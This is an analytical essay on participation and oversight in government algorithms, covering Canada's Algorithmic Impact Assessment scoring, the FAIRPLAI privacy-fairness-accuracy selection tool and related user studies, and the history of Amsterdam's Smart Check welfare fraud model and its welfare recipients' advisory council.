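Consultation is now worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points (13%) in the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, up from 2 of 46 (about 4%) in the previous version.

The questions themselves appear in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). A department must state whether it has engaged:

- internal partners, such as its legal services or privacy office;
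- external partners, such as academics, unions, Indigenous organisations or clients' representatives;
- the clients whom the system will affect most ("clients" is the directive's word for affected people);
- clients or communities whom the system will affect adversely.

These four questions are probably the ones that earn points, since a computer can score a yes or a no. The department must also name the stage at which each group came in, tick the areas where anyone raised significant concerns, and explain how it "documented, analyzed and addressed" the feedback. So the AIA covers what happened after the consultation, but mostly in text boxes, which a computer can't easily grade. If only the yes-or-no answers earn points, a department that rejected everything a disability group told it would score as well as one that redesigned its system in response.

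The first of the four is nearly automatic, because the directive already requires every department to consult its own lawyers at the concept stage. The other three take more effort. A department that consults nobody can still earn the deduction, because the remaining mitigation measures are worth 67 points, which is 87% of the maximum and five more than required.

A department at 55 points, on the other hand, has a good reason to consult its clients. If it doesn't consult the people most affected, it has to explain why in a document it will publish. But a department can earn full marks without giving anyone power over the result, which counts as tokenism on Arnstein's ladder.

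### What each level requires

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, after the directive's fourth review. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the aims as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The table is based on the amendments the Secretariat proposed in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The clause numbers changed before adoption, so some of the wording may have too.

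| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | In plain language | Same | Also points to a published explanation | Same as III |
| Explanation | How the system works in general | Also individual reasons for a refusal | Same as II | Same as II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone; people check quality and can override it | Same | A human makes the final decision | Same as III |
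| Training | Use of the system, at a high level | Same | Recurring, with technical content | Same as III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Same | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

At level II and above, departments must also complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the government's method for checking how a policy affects different groups of people.

In Baum and Laux's terms, levels I and II have a switch and levels III and IV have a gate. The switch was added after the April 2023 version of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which let systems at levels I and II make decisions without direct human involvement. That version already required a human to make the final decision at levels III and IV, but it required no notice at level I and no approval at levels I and II.

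Other proposed changes affect whether anyone would notice a failing system. Departments would have to record complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and use those records to find and correct problems. A senior official would have to approve the AIA and a summary of how the system is fair and effective. The department would send the summary to the Secretariat before the system goes live. Peer reviewers would examine the AIA as well as the system. Departments could no longer publish technical specifications in a journal instead of commissioning a review. The proposal would also remove the duty to release custom source code, which would make independent checks harder.

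The approvals come closest to human command, because a deputy head or the Treasury Board can refuse a whole system. The AIA gives them some information for that decision, since a department must state whether it considered alternatives without automation and what would happen if it didn't deploy the system. But a department that considered no alternatives can answer "no" and continue the assessment.

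### How a system drops a level

Suppose a department wants software to decide applications for a benefit. The system collects 93 of the 169 risk points, a raw score of 55%, which puts it at level III. The department also earns 63 of the 77 mitigation points, or 82%. The tool therefore takes 15% off the 93 points, leaving about 79, and 79 out of 169 is 47%. The system is now at level II. (Reading the rule as a deduction of fifteen percentage points would give 40%, which is also level II.)

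As a result, the software may refuse applicants without an officer making the decision. An assistant deputy minister, rather than the deputy head, can approve the software, and staff need less training. Applicants keep their right to individual reasons for a refusal, and the department still needs one peer reviewer.

The deduction changes a system's level only when its raw score is just above a boundary. Systems with raw scores from 51% to about 58% move down to level II, while a system at 60% drops to 51% and stays at level III. A wider range is affected at the top of the scale, where systems with raw scores from 76% to about 88% fall from level IV to level III and no longer need a second peer reviewer or the Treasury Board's approval.

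The deduction is sensible in principle, because requirements should depend on the residual risk, and a department that tests for bias, monitors its results and offers an easy appeal has presumably reduced that risk. A few easy measures won't meet the high threshold, and the deduction is too small to exempt a system with a raw score of 70% from human decision-making, however much paperwork the department completes. But the officer at level III may not help, since her review may be perfunctory.

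Seven of the mitigation questions award points for what the audit trail records, such as the version of the system behind each decision. Those records help someone reconstruct a wrongful refusal, but they don't prevent it. Departments must say whether they log overrides, but no mitigation question covers whether staff have the time or authority to override the system. Because all the points go into one total, good privacy measures can help to remove the officer from a system whose main danger is unfair refusals.

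Many of the measures are also compulsory. The directive requires every department to test for bias, monitor outcomes and tell clients how to challenge a decision, and the 2024 proposal adds a requirement to record overrides. Departments earn mitigation points for much the same measures. The deduction therefore partly rewards a department for obeying the directive, by exempting it from other requirements in the directive.

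Departments must state in the AIA whether the system will decide alone or support an officer, and must update the AIA when the system's functions or scope change. This limits the damage, because a department that assessed a system with an officer in the loop can't later remove the officer without reassessing the system. But the rule still lets documentation replace a person whose job is to stop a wrong decision. The government could avoid this and keep the incentive to mitigate by basing the requirement for a human decision on the raw score and letting good mitigation ease only the other requirements.

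### How departments use it

A published assessment of a model for managing Employment Insurance work illustrates the lower end of the scale. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, completed on an older version of the form, list a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The final score was also 30, so the model received no deduction, and it was rated level I. At that time, level I required no peer review, no Gender-based Analysis Plus and no notice to clients. Officers recalculated a claim if the client enquired about it, but a client who doesn't know about a model has less reason to enquire. Under the 2024 proposal, the department would have to give notice.

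The government's first AI Register, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems, few of which have a published AIA. Many may not need one, because the directive doesn't apply to tools that play no part in decisions about clients. Das and Ahmed (2026), who analysed all 409 entries, argue that such a register helps to set the boundaries of accountability rather than neutrally reflecting what the government does. *AI Governance on the Ground*, a 2024 World Privacy Forum report based on interviews with officials, found that the immigration department had produced nearly half of the published assessments.

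Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, an early trade press article, reported signs of trouble with compliance. The Secretariat's policy staff later wrote in the *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* that departments weren't consistently publishing peer reviews and that it was unclear when they had to release their AIAs. The directive's April 2023 version requires departments to publish both before a system goes into production.

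The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) again aimed to raise compliance and find ways to verify it. The Secretariat proposed having a senior official approve the AIA and publishing an annual summary of what departments report. These steps make it harder for a department to ignore the form, but the official who approves the answers normally runs the programme requesting the system.

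Peer review offers a more independent check. Under the Secretariat's 2025 guide, peer reviewers should validate both the content of the AIA and the technical soundness of the system. The department commissions the reviewers, who may be academics, government experts, researchers from non-governmental organisations or paid contractors. But peer review begins only at level II, so a department that understates its risks enough to be placed at level I avoids a review that might have revealed the understatement.

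It is harder to tell whether consultation has changed any safeguards, although departments already hold some of the evidence. They complete the AIA at the start of the design phase, when they answer questions about whom they will consult, and again before the system goes live, when they report whom they consulted. Comparing the two versions would show which plans changed, and the written answers might explain why. The Secretariat asks departments to publish the second version as the final result. If they also published the first, outsiders could compare them.

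## A tool that lets stakeholders trade off privacy, fairness and accuracy

Canadian departments must report whether they consulted people about a system, but they don't have to let those people choose between safeguards. *FAIRPLAI* (Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method meant to make that choice possible. It involves training many versions of a model with different levels of privacy and fairness, measuring how accurate each version is, and letting people pick one while the system is being designed.

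### Why an optimiser can't settle it

The lender wants its credit model to predict repayment accurately, protect the privacy of the people in its training data and treat groups fairly. Software can search for the best model only after someone decides how much of one goal to give up for another.

A trained model can leak information about the people whose records went into it. In a membership inference attack, someone probes the model to find out whether it learned from a particular person's record. That is damaging if, say, all the records came from people who had defaulted. Differential privacy limits these leaks by adding random noise during training. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results:

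Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a very small allowance, δ. ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. That maximum factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 22,000 at ε = 10.

*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) expresses the privacy budget, ε, as an attacker's success rate. At ε = 0.1, an attacker trying to tell whether a record was in the data is right at most 52.5% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. Above ε = 7, the limit is over 99%. The same calculation, e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε), gives 73% at ε = 1. These limits are for the worst case, in which the attacker already knows nearly all the other records. Existing attacks can fail even at ε = 7.

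The noise can hurt some groups more than others. The usual method for neural networks limits how much any one record can change the model and then adds noise. Records from a small group would often change the model more, so the limit removes more of what the model could have learned from them. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) gives an illustrative case of a model for courts. With ε = 1, accuracy falls from 82% to 77% for the majority and from 79% to 68% for the minority, while the gap between their false positive rates grows from 3 points to 10.

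Researchers first showed this effect in 2019. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) found in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* that it depends on the dataset and the measure. In census data on income, private training widened the gap between men and women in accuracy, but not in another standard measure of performance. Tuning the model specifically for private training didn't reliably remove the disparities. The lender would therefore have to measure the effect on its own data.

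Fairness measures can also conflict with each other. *Demographic parity* requires the same approval rate in every group. *Equal opportunity* requires the same approval rate among people who would repay. Suppose 60% of applicants in one group would repay and 40% in another. A perfect model approves exactly those people, which satisfies equal opportunity but leaves a gap of 20 percentage points in approval rates. To close the gap, the lender has to reject people in the first group who would repay or approve people in the second who would default. Whether it should do so depends partly on why the repayment rates differ, which the lender can't learn from the model.

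Better engineering can reduce the conflicts between privacy, fairness and accuracy but can't eliminate them. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) cites a proof that exact fairness and differential privacy can't both be achieved with more than trivial accuracy, although approximate fairness remains possible.

### From a frontier to a chosen model

A model lies on the *trade-off frontier*, or Pareto frontier, if no other available model is better in one respect without being worse in another. An optimiser can safely discard the models that aren't on the frontier, because for each of them there is an alternative that is at least as good in every respect and better in some. It can't choose among the rest without someone's priorities. FAIRPLAI collects those priorities as follows:

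1. Developers train models with a range of privacy budgets and different limits on the gap between groups.
2. They measure the accuracy, privacy and group gap of each model, and plot the results.
3. A stakeholder chooses a fairness measure, the largest acceptable gap, a privacy budget and a minimum level of performance. The full specification, which Sanchez and colleagues call a "policy tuple", also lists the sensitive attributes to check and says which goals take priority.
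4. The software removes every model that breaks the limits, looks for the most accurate of those left, and presents the candidates with explanations in plain language.
5. It stores the stakeholder's requirements, the models that met them, the final model and the reasons in a "selection contract".

The selection contract is the most useful part for oversight because an auditor could use it to compare what people asked for with what the organisation deployed. Evidence that people's input affected the deployed system is hard to find in Canada's published assessments.

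Whoever defined the tool's plain-language terms made a large part of the decision. "Strict" fairness allows a gap of at most 3 percentage points, "moderate" allows 5 and "lenient" allows 10. "Moderate" privacy covers budgets (ε) between 1 and 3, and at ε = 3 the worst-case attacker is right 95% of the time. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) suggests a better order, in which practitioners first limit the odds that an attacker learns something sensitive and then convert that limit into ε. A borrower could argue about those odds without knowing what epsilon is.

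Building the menu of models may itself reduce privacy. Demelius and colleagues warn that any tuning on private data leaks additional information, and FAIRPLAI trains many models on the same records before anyone picks one. Sanchez and colleagues certify each privacy budget with standard accounting software, but don't say whether the total includes the models that nobody chose.

The remaining part of FAIRPLAI is a private auditing loop, in which people would review explanations and unusual cases without exposing anyone's data. Sanchez and colleagues mention the loop in their abstract and say in their conclusion that it checks models after deployment, but they don't describe how it works or test it. It would be difficult to build because reviewers normally need the details of an unusual case, which differential privacy is designed to obscure.

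### What the experiments measured

Sanchez and colleagues tested four standard kinds of model on five public datasets, with privacy budgets (ε) from 0.1 to 10. They compared ordinary models with models under both privacy and fairness constraints. They also set targets for each dataset and checked whether the model that FAIRPLAI selected at ε = 1 met them.

| Dataset | Accuracy of ordinary models | Accuracy with privacy and fairness | Selected model: group gap (target) | Selected model: accuracy (target) |
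|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 80% | 51% | 4 points (5) | 82% (80%) |
| Portuguese school students | 89% | 57% | 6 points (5) | 77% (75%) |
| HIV drug trial | 82% | 61% | 3 points (3) | 72% (70%) |
| Diabetes survey | 72% | 66% | 7 points (5) | 76% (78%) |
| COMPAS (reoffending risk) | 76% | 69% | 5 points (5) | 76% (75%) |

The selected models met every target on three of the five datasets, but the two sets of results are hard to reconcile. On the census data, private and fair models were about as accurate as a coin toss, yet the selected model beat the ordinary ones. Selection might explain some of this, because the best model can do much better than the average. But in a separate test on the same data, private models reached only 68% accuracy even with the weakest privacy. Sanchez and colleagues have made their code public but don't explain the difference, so the success rate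 deserves little weight until someone reproduces it.

The tests are more convincing as evidence that each organisation needs its own frontier. On COMPAS, the gap in positive predictions between groups fell from 24 points under the strictest privacy to 7 under the weakest, while on the census data it stayed between 16 and 22 points. On the student data, accuracy peaked at ε = 1 and then dropped as privacy weakened, although one would expect weaker privacy to improve accuracy.

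No real stakeholder chose a model in any of these experiments; the researchers set the targets themselves. To test how well the software translates requests into specifications, they wrote requests in the style of a stakeholder. The software translated 86% of them fully correctly, but the requests used the tool's own vocabulary, which made the test easier. Participants also matched specifications to plain-language explanations with 91% accuracy, but the paper doesn't say who they were or how many took part. Recognising a correct explanation is also much easier than deciding how much privacy, fairness or accuracy to give up.

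Sanchez and colleagues leave studies with regulators, experts and affected communities to future work. Nobody has yet shown that people can use FAIRPLAI to express what they care about, that a group of them can agree, or that an organisation would deploy the group's choice over a model it preferred. Borrowers might not take part in the selection, since Sanchez and colleagues expect domain experts, policymakers and organisational leaders to make it.

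### Three models and a missing row

Suppose the lender's data team offers three models. The figures are invented.

| | Accuracy | Gap in approval rates | Privacy budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84% | 12 points | 8 |
| Model B | 80% | 4 points | 3 |
| Model C | 76% | 7 points | 0.5 |

All three models are on the frontier, because A is the most accurate, B has the smallest gap and C is the most private. A borrowers' representative who won't accept a gap above 5 points chooses B. The lender's data protection officer, who won't accept a privacy budget above 1, chooses C. Neither has made a mistake, and more computation wouldn't resolve their disagreement. No model meets both limits, so if the lender applies both, someone has to decide which to relax. FAIRPLAI lets a stakeholder rank the goals, but it has no procedure for two stakeholders who rank them differently. *EARN Fairness* (2024)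 addresses that problem by having 18 potential loan applicants explain their preferred fairness measures and negotiate a shared choice.

Before anyone sees the table, the data team has chosen the types of model, the range of budgets, the groups to compare and the definition of fairness. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) shows that the available trade-offs depend on how designers define fairness and people's benefit from a decision, and on the form of the decision rule. Calling the result "the frontier" can hide its dependence on these choices. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which describes stakeholders choosing between decision rules for a bank, notes that its plot may not show the whole frontier, because someone could always add more points.

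Some options missing from the table would be better than anything in it. The lender could collect more records from the underrepresented group, which might improve fairness without weakening privacy. It could reweight the training data, as Amsterdam did with its welfare fraud model. It could also add a human reviewer or use the model only for small loans, but these safeguards change how the lender uses the model, so they don't appear in a comparison of models.

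The table also has no row for going back to loan officers. If the borrowers' representative thinks the lender shouldn't score people at all, she can't choose that option. The most she can do is set limits so tight that every model fails, and the lender may treat that as a reason to loosen them. It would partly help to add a "no model" row showing the loan officers' accuracy and approval gap, and to agree beforehand that the lender won't deploy a model if none meets the limits.

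Stakeholders have to choose from a limited set of options, because nobody can compare every possible model and experts have to rule out the unlawful and the impossible. But stakeholders could help decide which options are included. If they join only after the data team has finished, the lender can let them choose freely and still control the outcome through the options it offers.

### What people did with a real choice

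In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, part of an older line of research, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) recruited 58 lay people online and showed them a model's decisions on loan applications. Participants marked decisions as fair or unfair and could change how much weight the model gave to factors such as income. When someone called a decision unfair, the researchers reversed its outcome, added the case to the training data and retrained the model.

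The effects were small. Pooling everyone's feedback lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 65.0% at worst. The ratio of the lowest group approval rate to the highest improved by about 2% on average for gender, marital status and age. About a quarter of participants gave feedback that worsened the gender ratio in their own version of the model. Participants couldn't see the effects of their feedback, so Taka and colleagues ran another study in which 66 people watched the fairness figures change as the model retrained.

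Seeing the figures didn't produce a fairer pooled model. When the researchers combined the "unfair" labels, the approval ratio improved for marital status, from 0.71 to 0.75, but fell for gender and age. When they also used the participants' weights, all three ratios fell. The ratio dropped from 0.68 to 0.53 for age and from 0.85 to 0.78 for gender, just below 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold for fairness.

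Pooling the participants' input may have caused some of the loss of fairness. On average, participants made their own versions fairer to different age groups, as measured by the average gap in error rates, but the combined model was less fair than the original. Many participants had labelled the same applications, sometimes in conflicting ways. They had only 20 minutes, and many found the task confusing or rushed. Some also rejected equal approval rates as the standard of fairness. Of the 66 participants, 31 said that people should be treated the same whether or not the law protects them, which is a different aim.

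Later studies asked people which fairness measure they wanted. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) had 26 people without AI expertise choose what to protect in a credit model, how to measure fairness and how much unfairness to tolerate. None of their 128 choices of measure was demographic parity, one of the measures experts use most and the one in FAIRPLAI's main privacy test. They most often chose counterfactual fairness, which checks whether a decision stays the same when only one fact about the applicant, such as age, changes. Custom measures came next, with 28 choices. Participants were also stricter than experts. For age, those who chose counterfactual fairness tolerated 6% unfairness on average, while common standards allow 10% or 20%.

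Even this study gave participants a fixed set of options. The researchers left four of their 30 recruits out of the analysis because those four cared about which facts the model should use, and the study was about outcomes. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction and helped 18 people write their own criteria. Only 15 of the resulting 47 criteria applied an existing measure. Another 18 could not be shown on a chart of accuracy, privacy and group gaps because they were rules about how the model should work, such as a ban on using gender or whether the applicant has a telephone.

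These are small studies of volunteers, whose answers did not bind any lender. Participants also mostly chose ways to judge a model rather than safeguards to fix it. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) is the large study closest to the choice FAIRPLAI offers. It surveyed 777 people in the United States about mortgages, hiring, prison sentences and health insurance, and the answers depended heavily on the setting. When respondents weighed fairness against hiding whose records had trained the system, 76% put fairness first in hiring, but 60% put privacy first for mortgages.

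The survey's wording may also have affected participants' choices. It described bias as "favouring" one group, and some participants said this was better than marginalising a group, although favouring one job applicant means passing over another. Between 68% and 80% chose accuracy over fairness in each setting, and Bosri and colleagues acknowledge that a different framing might have changed the answers.

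Unlike FAIRPLAI, the survey first asked whether automated decisions were acceptable at all. Only 46% said yes for mortgages and 33% for prison sentences, and people significantly preferred human decision-makers in every setting except insurance. The trade-off questions then offered only automated systems, and the researchers had removed the "no preference" option after a pilot. Respondents who considered automated sentencing completely unacceptable could either skip the question or choose between automated systems with different flaws.

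## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and the council of welfare recipients

In Amsterdam, representatives of the people a model would affect were able to say that they wanted no model at all. The city government was building a model called Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) to select welfare applications for investigation, and it consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients. In March 2022 the Participation Council told the city to stop. The city removed some of the inputs the Participation Council had criticised, continued for another twenty months, and then dropped the model after testing it on real applicants.

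Much of the evidence comes from an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes what happened, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the figures. The city gave the reporters its code and several versions of the model. It couldn't legally share applicants' records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and sent back totals by group.

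### What the model did

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and may pass it to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or turn up at their home. Payments may be late during an investigation. According to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

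The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year. It also had reason to be careful, because that year it emerged that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, had been falsely accused over six years, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

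Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose predictions are fairly easy to trace. It calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, who heads a University of Amsterdam lab that the city consulted, warned that it could learn the investigators' prejudices from them. The files were also unrepresentative, because more than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

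*Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry on Smart Check, describes runtime review by three employees: one checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision. Any of them could clear an applicant, but they had no power to withdraw the model. The city also planned training and written instructions to counter automation bias.

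### Reweighting the past

In May 2022 the city tested the first model on eleven months of recent applications. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

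The choice of measure affected which group the model appeared to treat more harshly. The model was wrong about 40% of the Dutch applicants it flagged and 33% of the other applicants it flagged, so by this measure it was harder on Dutch applicants. The city rejected the measure as too focused on efficiency.

To correct the bias, the data team reweighted the training data, making some past investigations count for more than others. A common formula calculates a weight for each combination of nationality and outcome by dividing the number of investigations expected if the two were unrelated by the actual number. In an invented example of 200 investigations, split equally between Western and non-Western nationals and between two outcomes, the expected number for each combination is 50.

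| | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 40 files, weight 1.25 | 60 files, weight 0.83 |
| Non-Western | 60 files, weight 0.83 | 40 files, weight 1.25 |

Every cell now counts as 50 files, so nationality no longer predicts the outcome in the weighted data. If migrants are more likely to have many past addresses, for example, the model becomes less likely to flag a file as suspicious for that reason. The files themselves are not altered, and nationality is still not an input to the model. The city's weights increased and decreased the influence of the same groups as the weights in this example.

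Reweighting worked on the old applications. Lighthouse Reports confirmed that Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrong flags, and in the city's tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. The model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, as did the difference between groups in how often a flag was wrong.

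### Who had a say, and when

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally since about 2021, objected. When he saw the plan in February 2023, he thought it had unfixable problems. He wrote to officials that reweighting might equalise the treatment of migrants overall but still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

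The Participation Council had up to 15 members, among them benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. Dutch law requires municipalities to involve welfare recipients in how they run the system, and bodies like this are the usual way of doing it. City staff presented Smart Check in the autumn of 2021, about two years after work on it began, and two more meetings followed. Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, records the objections in the Participation Council's formal advice:

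- Inputs such as year of birth would build in bias, and it was discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud.
- It was disproportionate to process so much personal data to catch so few people. The letter put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%.
- The city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

A data scientist can address the first objection by deleting a column from the data. The others concern whether the city should have such a system. The council concluded in its letter that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued".

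The city addressed the objection it could fix by dropping age and other inputs that might introduce bias. It also took what it described as additional care to demonstrate responsible use of personal data, and then tested the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters that the Participation Council was never going to support the idea because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system. He may have been right about its likely answer, but if so, the purpose of the three meetings is unclear. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agreed that the group had distrusted the model from the start.

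Elected city councillors were the last to get involved. They heard about Smart Check in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking them to vote.

### The pilot

In mid-2023 the city used Smart Check to screen nearly 1,600 live applications. Unlike in the earlier tests, a wrong flag could lead to an investigation. The model's biases had also changed direction.

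| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch | Women |
| First model, old applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, old applications | Almost no difference between Western and non-Western | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also failed at its main purpose. Investigations mostly went up, and flagged applications were barely more or less likely to warrant investigation than those caseworkers had picked. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for flagging was too low, which is plausible because the model was trained on files in which more than half the applicants had a problem. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but the reversal of the bias is much harder to explain.

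The comparison between the model and caseworkers is weaker than it looks. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse's methodology states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. If so, the city was comparing the model's results with caseworkers' results on earlier applications from different people.

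The city's summary of its own evaluation is also more favorable. According to Open Research Amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account deserves more weight on performance because Lighthouse has published the underlying totals, although the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results when it reran the tests.

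However, "inconclusive" may be the right word for the difference between men and women. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 10% of everyone. A 22% gap would then mean that it wrongly flagged roughly 88 women and 72 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five. A pilot of this size could show that the model wasn't clearly fair, but was very unlikely to prove it fair.

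### Why the city stopped

De Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. His team still didn't think this was a reason to scrap it, and wanted about another 12 months of testing. In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman (a member of the city's executive) in charge of social affairs, told councillors he had decided to stop the pilot.

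The official reason was that the city couldn't meet its condition of ruling out unintended discrimination with certainty. A few months later, Groot Wassink gave councillors a more political reason. He said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would "rightly" have criticised him.

The project ended because of the pilot results and an alderman who expected to answer for them in public. The results alone weren't enough, since the people who knew them best wanted to continue. De Zwart's advice may have contributed, given its timing, but he had been making much the same case since February.

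It is hard to argue that the Participation Council's letter played a similar role. The city carried on for twenty months after receiving it, and officials treated the apparent success of reweighting as permission to proceed. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the city executive's reply to the local audit office, still called a ban on algorithms undesirable and unnecessary on 10 October 2023. If the pilot had gone well, the city would very probably have kept the model, even though the objections about proportionality and democratic control would have been just as strong.

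Open Research Amsterdam gives citizens more credit. It says that the decision was up to city councillors, whose concerns reflected those of the Participation Council, and that this led to the end of Smart Check. But the councillors agreed to the decision only on 17 April 2024, nearly five months after Groot Wassink had announced it. The city itself had also worried about bias from the beginning.

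The consultation changed the model's inputs, but the Participation Council could only advise on whether to use the model at all. Groot Wassink was the human in command, and he used his power to refuse. He acted on evidence that the city had obtained by exposing real applicants to the risk of a needless investigation, even though the council had asked it not to.

### Participation as a source of legitimacy

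In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned researchers about "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people to make a decision look legitimate. They distinguish three kinds of participation. In participation as work, people's data or labour improves a system, often without their consent. In participation as consultation, designers ask for views in short projects and then decide. Participation as justice is a long-term partnership that benefits both sides. They argue that consultation can become a performance when cities require workshops before granting a permit and the experts then ignore what people tell them.

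The suspicion reflects the history of participatory design, which began in the 1970s with Scandinavian workers who helped design the technology they would use at work. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes how large American corporations adopted the method in the same period to make better office products at lower cost, a goal that did not require them to benefit the participants.

Smart Check supports a good part of the critique. The people in the 3,400 old files contributed to the model without volunteering. The Participation Council was involved for six months, and the city used its ideas for improving the model but set aside its view that there should be no model. On a page listing examples of citizen participation in AI, Open Research Amsterdam credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" on Smart Check but doesn't mention that the council advised the city to stop. The platform's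 fuller account of the project does include this. The Algorithm Register entry, last edited in September 2025, doesn't mention the Participation Council either. It marks the model as out of use but still includes the claim that the model selects applications better than staff do.

The critique fits less well in one respect, because nobody manufactured the Participation Council's consent. The council refused in writing and withdrew, and critics of the city can now quote its letter. But withdrawing also meant that the council took no part in deciding which groups to protect when the city later reweighted the data. The correction for nationality made things worse for full-time parents.

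Defenders of participatory design mostly accept that consultation can be hollow, and propose giving people more power earlier. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) argues that many projects take AI as given and ask people only for design input. It says communities should help set the agenda and establish who is accountable before anyone develops a system. Delgado and colleagues, in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), found that projects vary widely in how much say people get. Sloane and colleagues don't want to abandon participation either, but they doubt that a company driven by profit and scale will ever share control. That doubt applies less obviously to a city.

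*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) offers a test for whether participation is real. Its atlas of 131 projects includes a project only if public documents show that affected people, their representatives or frontline staff have a way to influence decisions about the system. Participation in these projects more often concerns defining the problem, evaluating the system or governing it than building the model, which is some evidence that participation can reach the larger questions. But Smart Check would probably pass this test, because the Participation Council's advice led to the removal of inputs. A record of influence therefore doesn't show whether people could have said no to the system.

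Giving the Participation Council a veto would have had its own problems. The council represented welfare recipients and not the other residents who pay for benefits, and rejecting the model meant keeping caseworkers who also made biased decisions. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, described the eventual shutdown as a decision to go back to a process with its own biases. Van der Vliet answered that her group had always called the existing process discriminatory.

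Elected councillors were better placed to weigh these interests and could have done so in 2022, taking the Participation Council's letter into account. Because the city told them so late, neither they nor the Participation Council authorised the pilot. By the end, the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### What Amsterdam did next

The elected city council abolished the Participation Council on 24 January 2024, about two months after Smart Check ended. The municipality's explanatory note cites an evaluation that found the participation system wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not link the abolition to Smart Check.

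A year later, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) established a successor. The executive appoints the new advisory council's six to twelve members, and former members of the Participation Council can't join. The stated reason is to give other people a turn, but the rule also excludes everyone who dealt with Smart Check as a council member. The executive must supply information in time and explicitly consider any advice that arrives by the deadline, normally six weeks. It doesn't have to follow the advice, so the new council is no higher on Arnstein's ladder than the old one.

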